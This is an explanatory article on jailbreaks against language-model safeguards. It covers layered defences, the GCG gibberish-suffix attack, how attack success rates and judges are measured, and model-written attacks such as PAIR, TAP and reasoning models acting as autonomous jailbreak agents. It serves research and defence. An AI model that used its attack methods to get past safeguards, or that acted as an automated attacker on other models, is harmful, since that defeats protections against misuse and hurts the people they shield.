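# Attacks on language model safeguards written or reworded by language models

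## Safeguards, adversarial prompts and fixed suffixes

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. These models can also help people cause harm, so developers prohibit certain kinds of help, such as writing malicious software or advising on biological weapons, and build safeguards. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving prohibited help, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the help despite the safeguards.

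People found the early jailbreaks mostly by hand. Researchers have since automated the work with programs that search for strings of meaningless tokens, and with language models that write fluent prompts or reword a refused request until another model answers it. Fluent text is harder to stop than a fixed string, partly because of the information available to each safeguard when it acts.

### The layers around a deployed model

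The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. People or other AI models rate its answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper on monitoring with less computation, describes this training as the first line of defence but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The trained model can judge a request only from the conversation, but it can give a partial answer instead of complying fully or refusing. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a form of training based on the safety of the answer rather than the user's intentions. The model can then answer a virology question in general terms and leave out the laboratory detail.

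The protection this layer gives on its own varies a good deal between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Guard models are separate classifiers that label prompts, answers or whole exchanges as safe or unsafe. A guard model that checks only the prompt must predict what the answer will contain. One that checks the answer can judge the text itself, however the user elicited it, but may not see the question that would show its purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a system in which a fast classifier scans the messages in every conversation, checking only whether they concern the sensitive topics of biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If they do, a second model, trained to reason about safety, places the answer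 in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In two of the three GPT-5.6 models, further classifiers read the activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it writes. If these resemble activations that precede a harmful answer, the system holds back the text while a separate check decides whether to release it.

OpenAI measured the recall of its monitors, the share of high-risk cases they flagged, on a deliberately difficult test set. For biology, recall was 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on answers and 94.8% overall. The higher overall figure suggests that checking prompts and checking answers catch partly different cases. For cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on prompts, 79.8% on answers and 80.6% overall, so checking both caught little more than checking answers alone.

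Guard models add computing costs and block some harmless requests. Anthropic found that its first generation of guard models, the Constitutional Classifiers, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Declining or blocking a legitimate request is called over-refusal, and developers can accept more of it in exchange for security. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened its "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block because they are close to harmful ones. Better engineering eases this trade-off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a system that refuses 0.05% of production traffic and needs a fortieth of the computation of the baseline classifier, which evaluates whole exchanges.

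The outermost layer monitors activity across conversations and accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to find conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate. The company can warn an account holder or close the account. Much of this happens after the model has answered, so it cannot be relied on to prevent the first harmful answer, and its value depends on the assumption that serious harm takes many answers. OpenAI states this assumption in its threat model for biology. It expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would hinder the attacker even if a single answer slipped through.

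The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this combination of measures defence-in-depth. If two layers each miss one attack in ten, and miss independently, only one attack in a hundred passes both. But if they miss the same attacks, one in ten still passes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that detectors built from language models may fail together with the models they monitor. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers for this reason. Experiments are needed to show whether the layers fail separately under a fluent attack.

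### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and access

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas prompt injection involves a third party who hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. These instructions are meant to turn the model against its user's purpose, so the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues explain that language models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data through the same channel, with nothing to mark which is which. They also use the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user overrides the instructions of whoever built the application, but here prompt injection refers only to third-party attacks. This section mainly covers jailbreaks, and includes prompt injection where the same automated attackers produce both.

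Attackers also differ in how much access they have. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone can have this access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. A black-box attacker can do little more than send prompts and read replies, like an ordinary customer. A grey-box attacker has more access than that but less than a white-box attacker. For instance, a tester might be unable to download the model but able to see the verdicts of its guard models.

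In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) argue that defenders should mainly worry about grey-box attackers, because companies keep their weights secret and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little further training instead of a clever prompt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* supports the second point. Basic techniques cheaply remove refusal behaviour from open-weight models, and whoever runs the model can also switch off the guard models.

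White-box attacks threaten the big commercial chatbots mainly because they can transfer. An attack developed on an open model sometimes works on a closed one whose internals the attacker has never seen.

### The fixed suffix of 2023

The best-known automated jailbreak became famous because it transferred between models. Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson described it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), and it soon became known as GCG, for greedy coordinate gradient. GCG leaves the prohibited request unchanged and appends a suffix of about 20 tokens, the words and fragments of words in which a language model processes text. A program searches for a suffix that makes the model more likely to open its answer with agreement than with a refusal. It guides the search with gradients, which are calculated from the model's weights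 and indicate which changes to the text are likely to help. The suffix doesn't have to mean anything, and it is usually gibberish.

The group ran the search over many requests and more than one open model at once. This produced a universal jailbreak, meaning a suffix that worked on a wide range of requests. It also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the researchers had been attacking an open chatbot from Meta when Wang decided to try the method on ChatGPT, and they were surprised when it succeeded. Fredrikson concluded that people can attack a very large closed model by studying small free ones.

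Jain and colleagues put the budget for this search at 513,000 model evaluations spread over two models, and estimate that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can change a pixel by any small amount, so gradients lead fairly directly to an image that fools the classifier, and one to five gradient computations may be enough. In text, an attacker can only replace one whole token with another, and the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of the swap.

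The attacker has to run this search only once, however, and can then reuse the suffix. How often it works depends on the target model. In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested such attacks on five small open models. The attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Guanaco and 79% against Vicuna, the two models used in the search. Transfer to models not used in the search was uneven, with success rates of 70% for Falcon, 12% for MPT and 4% for ChatGLM.

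A finished suffix is also the same string every time, so a defender who has seen it once can look for it. Because it is gibberish, it has high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it a low probability, and a simple filter can detect this.

### Three ways to ask how a film ends

Attacks in ordinary language have neither weakness. As a harmless example, suppose a cinema has told its website's assistant not to reveal the ending of a certain film. A visitor types "How does the film end?" and the assistant declines.

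A fixed-suffix attack sends the same five-word question, undisguised, followed by twenty tokens of gibberish. The suffix also stays the same when the visitor asks who the murderer is or how another film ends.

In a model-written attack, a language model composes the whole message. The message is fluent prose, perhaps a paragraph long, and may add a setting and a tone that the visitor's own five-word question lacked. In many experiments the attacking model revises its message after each refusal, and the new version need not share a sentence with the last. Every version has the same goal of getting the assistant to reveal the ending.

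A paraphrase attack keeps the visitor's request and changes only the wording, for example to "What happens in the last scene?" It contains no gibberish or invented setting, and somebody who had never heard of jailbreaks might type the same thing. There is no sharp border between paraphrase attacks and model-written attacks, because language models usually do the rewording too. A fair test for a paraphrase is whether a reader would say that it asks for the same thing as the original and adds nothing.

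A filter that looks for a known string can stop the suffix but not the other two. Refusal training may also fail when a question is reworded, even though the model understands both versions. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this to mismatched generalisation. A model acquires its abilities from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers, so there are inputs that it understands but has never learned to refuse.

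A guard model on the output seems better placed, because the film's ending is the same whichever question elicited it. Real cases are harder than the film example because much of what developers worry about also has honest uses. Anthropic says that in security work such as writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The text of an answer may show neither. Account monitoring uses different evidence and can identify a visitor who has asked about the last scene forty times in an afternoon, but by then one of those attempts may have worked.

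### Why developers attack their own models

The companies that build safeguards are among the heaviest users of automated attacks. Fredrikson told Carnegie Mellon University that learning to mount an attack is often the first step towards a strong defence, and that many proposed defences in computer vision build directly on the attacks. Testers use the term red-teaming for attacks meant to improve defences. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, with techniques including optimisation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It has also trained a dedicated attacking model, GPT-Red, which improves by training against the models it attacks and is strongest at prompt injection.

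OpenAI tried the best universal jailbreak from that search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI added further mitigations. OpenAI then reuses old attacks as routine checks. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company tested GPT-6 Astra against the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, as well as with its newest automated attackers.

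The 0% applies only to a single attack that the defender already knew. UK AISI tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards over several rounds before launch, with grey-box access that no real attacker would have, including the exact wording of the policy and the safety monitor's reasoning. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each one, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

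## How attack success is measured

To measure how well an attack works, researchers start with a list of requests that the model under test, called the target, should refuse. The attacker turns each request into one or more prompts, the target answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer counts as a jailbreak. The judge can be a person but is more often a program, because a single study can produce many thousands of answers.

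The resulting figure is called the attack success rate, a slightly misleading name. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, it is usually the share of requests that succeeded, not the share of attacks. If an attacker makes 20 attempts at each of 100 requests, and at least one attempt works for 88 of the requests, the rate is 88%, even though as many as 1,912 of the 2,000 attempts may have failed.

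### What the judge counts

The crudest judge searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without them as a success, even if the answer is useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an earlier paper's report of 43% success against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but the answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent. They then paid five people to rate 1,361 answers to jailbreaks and compared the ratings with those of automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search scored answers 0.48 higher than people did on average. It also tended to rank less effective jailbreaks above more effective ones.

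The StrongREJECT judge is a language model that follows written instructions to score answers. It gives refusals a 0. For any other answer, it rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, then averages the two ratings. Its scores differed from human ratings by about 0.08 on average, with almost no overall tendency to be too high or too low.

The two kinds of judge can give very different results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages, using 50 requests on each of three small open models. The phrase search counted 144 successes out of 150, while a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions counted four. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

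Most judges are better than this but still unreliable. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) compared judges for PAIR, their method for having one language model write attacks on another. They collected 100 pairs of prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks, and three experts labelled each pair, with 95% agreement. GPT-4 came closest to the experts' majority verdict, agreeing with it 88% of the time, but it counted 16% of the failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard, an open guard model, made that mistake with 7% of the failed attacks but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues still chose Llama Guard, because they thought it more important to avoid counting harmless answers as jailbreaks and because other researchers can rerun an open model.

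Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what such errors do to a success rate. Let α be the true rate with one attempt per request, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the false positive rate. On average, the reported rate will be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The last two columns of this table show the formula's results for the judges that Chao and colleagues compared. These results are rough because the error rates are based on only 100 pairs.

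| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives | Reported rate if the true rate is 50% | Reported rate if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% | 55% | 20% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| Phrase search | 80% | 23% | 16% | 54% | 26% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% | 15% | 5% |
| Trojan Detection Challenge classifier | 81% | 11% | 30% | 41% | 14% |
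| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% | 30% | 9% |

Llama Guard would greatly understate the success rate of a strong attack and nearly double that of a weak one. False positives matter most when a defence is good, because almost all attacks then fail and the judge has many chances to count a failure as a success. The BERT classifier gets the 5% case right only because its false positives and false negatives happen to cancel out.

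A judge's error rates can also change with the target model. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack actually succeeds half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rate is still 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the judge more often mistakes failures for successes on the first model and successes for failures on the second. In a real case they cite, two judges often mislabeled one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

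*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges do much worse on answers to attacks than their published accuracy suggests. The researchers tested four well-known judges against 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models. On a balanced subset, half harmful and half harmless, the judges did little better than chance. They would look better on a full run, because another judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. But flagged answers are the ones counted as successes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false positives. Adding judges didn't solve the problem, since they were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong.

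A language model judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested PAIR and three other automated attacks, and counted a success only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, and PAIR's fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's output. They used only ten prompts, and their standard was strict, since a judge that recognises a real jailbreak 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that single verdicts are unstable, but the lower rates are not necessarily more accurate.

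### What counts as an answer

Newer judges require more than the absence of a refusal. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the target understood the original question and answered it completely. One language model splits the answer into units of meaning, and another selects the units relevant to the question. Two more score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and the selecting model uses their comments to revise it until the combined score stops improving. A final model reads only the selected text and the original question, then decides whether the attack succeeded.

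Huang and colleagues tested JailMeter on 330 answers that they had labelled by hand, none of which contained an explicit refusal. It agreed with the labels 97.27% of the time. They had labelled only 73 of the answers as successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 78%. JailMeter still did well, finding 69 of the 73 with only five false alarms. Given the StrongREJECT instructions instead, the same underlying model found about a quarter of the successes. This comparison may favour JailMeter, because Huang and colleagues wrote both the judge and the labelling rule, and StrongREJECT was designed for a somewhat different definition of success.

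Definitions of attack success differ considerably. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people judge whether the target had tried to comply, and they could label an answer harmful even if its information was wrong. This suits a developer checking whether refusal training held. Estimating how much an attacker could do with the answers requires a stricter test.

The stricter test is particularly important for reworded requests. Huang and colleagues found that several methods that restate a request, break it up or revise it repeatedly had much lower success rates than their inventors had reported. The final prompt often differed in meaning from the original, so the target answered a different question. For example, someone who wants to know how a particular film ends might, after several rewordings, get a helpful reply about how mystery films usually end. A judge that looks only for refusals would count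 this reply as a success. JailMeter would not, although Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker could learn to mislead it too, since it also consists of language models.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

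1 − (1 − p)^K.

If an attack has a 3% chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. Two testers could therefore correctly report 3% and 46% for the same attack on the same model, if one measures success per attempt and the other measures success within 20 attempts.

Attacks succeed much more easily on some requests than on others. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used a language model to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. As judged by GPT-4, GPT-4o complied with 57% of the requests on the first attempt and 88% within 20 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, all 20 would have failed for only about one request in 20 million, but they failed for 12 of the 100. Success rates in the study often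 began to level off after about ten attempts, which also suggests that the remaining requests were much harder. Even these might succeed with more attempts, since GPT-4o complied with every request on a separate list of 50 within 100 attempts.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Within 20 attempts, it was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, 73% with a rule-based judge and 65% with Llama-3 70B.

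The average success rate for single attempts is therefore a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed. A model that always answers half of the requests on a list and never answers the rest scores 50% on a single attempt, and so does a model that has a 50% chance of answering each request each time. After 20 attempts, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores almost 100%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the chance of success as unknown and uses a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the chance vary instead of fixing it at the average.

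Chouldechova and colleagues observed the same effect in two versions of Llama 2. They varied the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough for at least one of 49 attempts to succeed.

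Comparisons between attacks can be unfair if one gets more attempts. In a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new method scored 89% and GCG, the fixed-suffix attack, scored 31%. The new method counted as successful if the best of its 392 answers passed the judge, whereas GCG got only one answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

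Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna reversed when they changed how many answers each attack was allowed per request. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 answers, while a rival scored 32% with one. When both were allowed at most five, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the rival 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole difference.

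Repeating a request can produce a high success rate even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study of the same model, using about 50 attempts, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times at an ordinary temperature. The success rate was 50% when the answers were graded with StrongREJECT's instructions and about 42% based on an informal reading. With one attempt, the rate had been zero.

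Researchers should compare 50 attempts with a model-written attack to 50 attempts at the plain request. Otherwise they can't tell how much of the attack's success comes from the wording and how much from repeated attempts. The past-tense study largely avoids this problem because its first rewording alone raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 57%.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge has a 7% false positive rate, like Llama Guard in the comparison above, and the target gives 20 harmless answers to a request. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 77% chance that it will count at least one of those answers as a success. With GPT-4's 16% rate, the chance is 97%. Real errors on similar answers are probably related, which would reduce these figures, but the problem still gets worse with every additional attempt. An accurate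 judge is therefore more important for a high success rate over many attempts than for a low rate over a single attempt.

Finally, some requests on the lists aren't harmful. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues used were written for the earlier study and were meant to violate companies' usage policies. One is for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. Not surprisingly, the models in the earlier study answered between 31% and 52% of the list without any jailbreak. Other lists contain near-duplicates. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular test set, are for essentially the same thing. Short lists also make the measured success rate less precise. With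 50 requests and a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

### Whether the answers are any good

A jailbroken model may give a complete, relevant answer that is worse than its usual answers. In 2024, Souly and colleagues found early signs that jailbreaks which get past refusal training also tend to make models less capable. The effect is hard to measure directly because few people can judge whether dangerous instructions would work, and testing them would be unsafe.

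In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, and then using eight jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. Accuracy fell by up to 92%, depending heavily on the attack. The loss was close to zero for some attacks, but over 90% for those in which a language model rewords the request, including PAIR. Huang and colleagues object that questions like these may not represent real malicious requests. Even so, the result suggested that many apparent successes were of little use to an attacker.

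More capable models seem to lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of harmless biology questions. The questions were multiple-choice, so the researchers could compare a model's accuracy with and without each jailbreak. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points) when it could reason at length before answering.

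Much of the difference comes from jailbreaks that disguise the text of the request. Weaker models often failed to work out the question, while stronger ones could recover it and answer normally. Performance fell more on questions that required reasoning than on those that required only recall. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%, so small losses on exam questions may not mean small losses on more complicated work.

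The attack that was best at evading Anthropic's guard models reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers' safety arguments should not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable. OpenAI's tests support this in another field, cybersecurity, where GPT-5.6 solved almost as many tasks under a universal jailbreak as without one.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one family of models and assumed that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones. They also acknowledge that they measured the loss separately from whether a jailbreak works, and that most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current guard models.

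None of the 28 jailbreaks needed a language model to compose it, so the study did not retest the kind of attack that had shown the largest losses in 2025. Those losses may have a different cause, which is that the attacker accidentally changes the question while rewording it. A stronger target is better at recovering a disguised question, but it cannot recover one that the attacker has changed. If these accidental changes explain most of the loss from rewording, an attacker that keeps closer to the original request would probably reduce the loss more than a stronger target would.

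## Experiments in which one model writes attacks on another

Researchers were using language models to attack other language models before ChatGPT existed. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that would make a chatbot say something offensive. Developers usually paid people to look for such failures, which was expensive and limited how many they found. Perez and colleagues instead had Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, write half a million questions that might open a conversation. A chatbot built on the same model answered them, and a smaller model labelled each answer as offensive or not.

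The questions drew 18,444 offensive answers, a rate of 3.7%. Only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of those that paid testers had written for an earlier dataset, so the model and the testers were probably finding different failures. The task was easier than jailbreaking because any offensive answer counted, and the attacker didn't have to get the chatbot to answer a particular request it had learned to refuse.

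Perez and colleagues also trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive answers from the chatbot. The most successful version drew such answers more than 40% of the time, but it mostly repeated one kind of question, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A high success rate can therefore come from a single weakness, which a developer could fix without making the chatbot much safer in general.

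### Propose, observe, score, revise

Later experiments gave the attacker a specific prohibited request and let it learn from its failures. In most of them, the attacker sends the target a prompt, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker uses both the answer and the score to revise the prompt. This loop repeats until the judge reports a success or the attacker runs out of attempts. If the request were for the ending of a film, a flat refusal would score low, and a reply that revealed part of the last scene would score higher. Researchers write the attacker's instructions at the start, and the loop then runs without human intervention. It needs only black-box access to the target.

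PAIR, which Chao and colleagues released in October 2023, is the standard example. They tested seven target models on 100 requests, ten from each of ten categories of misuse. Mixtral, an open model, wrote the prompts and had up to 90 attempts at each request. Each prompt started a new conversation with the target, so only the attacker could learn from earlier attempts. The last two columns of the table show what share of the attacks that worked on Vicuna also worked on another target.

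| Target | PAIR's success rate (share of 100 requests) | Average queries per success | Transfer of PAIR prompts from Vicuna | Transfer of GCG suffixes from Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | – | – |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 25% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 1% | 0% |
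| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |

These rates show how much models of the same period differed. Chao and colleagues attribute the low rates for Llama 2 and the two Claude models to extensive safety training. All seven targets are obsolete, so the rates can't be used to predict how PAIR would do against a current model.

GCG needs the target's weights, so Chao and colleagues could run it directly only on Vicuna, where it succeeded on 56% of the requests, and Llama 2, where it succeeded on 2%. GCG used about 256,000 queries per request, while PAIR's successful attacks on Vicuna took ten on average. Each PAIR success took about 34 seconds and cost about three cents, while GCG needed 1.8 hours on a data-centre processor.

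The query counts exaggerate PAIR's advantage somewhat. PAIR's average leaves out the requests on which it failed after using all its attempts. GCG's queries run privately on the attacker's own copy of a model, whereas PAIR sends each query to the target, whose developer can log it. An attacker can also reuse a universal suffix, while PAIR starts again for every request. But PAIR was clearly more practical for an attacker without the target's weights or a powerful computer.

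PAIR's prompts also transferred better than GCG's suffixes to most targets. Prompts written for Vicuna worked on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro about a quarter of the time, compared with 4% for the suffixes, although the suffixes did slightly better on GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues think fluent prompts exploit weaknesses that many models share because the models learn from similar text. If so, a developer cannot assume that an attack written for another developer's model will fail against its own model.

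PAIR succeeded most often on the first or second attempt of a run, and in very long runs the attacker model got stuck repeating itself and did worse. Much of PAIR's success probably came from starting many new runs rather than from revising prompts within a run.

In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2024) turned PAIR's single line of revisions into a branching search called TAP. At each step, the attacker writes several variants of the prompt. A second model, the evaluator, discards any variant that no longer matches the original request, and the target answers the rest. The evaluator then scores the answers and keeps the best prompts for the next round. This filtering partly remedies the drift in meaning that Huang and colleagues found in many rewording attacks.

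In tests on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, TAP succeeded on 90% against GPT-4, 94% against GPT-4o and 60% against Claude 3 Opus. PAIR succeeded on 60%, 78% and 24%. To find out which parts of TAP's search helped, Mehrotra and colleagues removed them one at a time in tests on GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84% of the requests. Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%. Without the check for off-topic prompts, it fell to 72%, a difference of six requests, but the method needed more than twice as many queries.

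GPT-4 both guided the search and judged whether it had succeeded, so any failed attack that GPT-4 misclassified as a jailbreak ended the search and counted as a success. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated GPT-4's false positive rate at 13%. They also graded the answers by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, and got broadly similar results.

Results on Llama 2 give reason to doubt that fluent attacks are always stronger. TAP succeeded on only 4% of the 50 requests, while GCG succeeded on 54% of the same list. But in later tests by Chao and colleagues, which used a different list and a different judge, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 was 2%, slightly worse than that of the fluent attacks.

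### Reasoning models as attackers

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, tested whether reasoning models could attack other models without the scaffolding that PAIR and TAP build around the attacker. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and the target could not see the attacker's reasoning. The study used four attackers, nine targets and 70 requests in seven categories. Every attacker had a ten-turn conversation with every target about every request, for a total of 25,200 messages. Unlike PAIR's targets, these saw the whole conversation, so an attacker could build up to its request gradually.

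Three language models scored each reply from 0 to 5. Hagendorff and colleagues counted a jailbreak only when a reply got the top score, which they reserved for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Their headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any attacker got a top-scoring reply from any target in any turn, so with 36 pairings and ten turns, each request had 360 chances. Top scores were much rarer among individual replies, at 7.89% for cybercrime, the category where attacks succeeded most often, and 2.31% for drugs, where they succeeded least often.

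Success rates varied widely between attackers. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one of the nine targets for 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for 13%. The rates varied even more between targets. At least one attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of the requests, against GPT-4o on 61%, against o4-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on about a third, and against Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86%, or two requests. These figures are imprecise because there were only 70 requests, but Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver's 2025 preprint gives 95% confidence intervals of 81% to 95% for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.8% to 9.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet, so the small sample doesn't explain the gap between them.

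As a control, the researchers sent the 70 requests directly to each target. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring replies, with only three. The conversations therefore made a large difference, though the comparison isn't quite fair because each target replied to a request once when asked directly, but 40 times in conversations with the four attackers.

A further control gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long reasoning stage, in place of the reasoning models. Only four of 900 replies got the top score. This result can't be compared with the 90% for DeepSeek-R1, because the control used a random subset of the requests and counted replies. The experiment also doesn't establish Hagendorff and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning is essential. Replies to DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.89 on average, compared with 1.85 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.55 for Qwen3 235B, which is also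 a reasoning model, so reasoning probably helped but wasn't enough by itself.

The attacks were autonomous in that nobody intervened during the conversations, but the researchers had refined the attackers' instructions in extensive trials. When they gave only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker did not appear to succeed. The attackers' methods of persuasion came mostly from the refined instructions. This weakens the study's claim that such attacks are now open to non-experts, since somebody first had to work out what to tell the attacker, though anyone with a copy of the instructions could then use them.

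### Attackers that refuse or lose track

The attacker is usually a commercial or open chatbot with its own safeguards, and it may not follow instructions to write attacks. Chao and colleagues tried three attackers against Vicuna. GPT-3.5 was the largest but succeeded least, on 69% of the requests, compared with 78% for Vicuna attacking itself and 88% for Mixtral. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and its difficulty keeping to the required format.

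Among the reasoning models used as attackers, Qwen3 235B often told the target which tactics it was going to use, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 would recognise that it had obtained a harmful answer, raise ethical objections and withdraw. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop asking questions. Of the four, only Grok 3 Mini regularly pressed the target for more.

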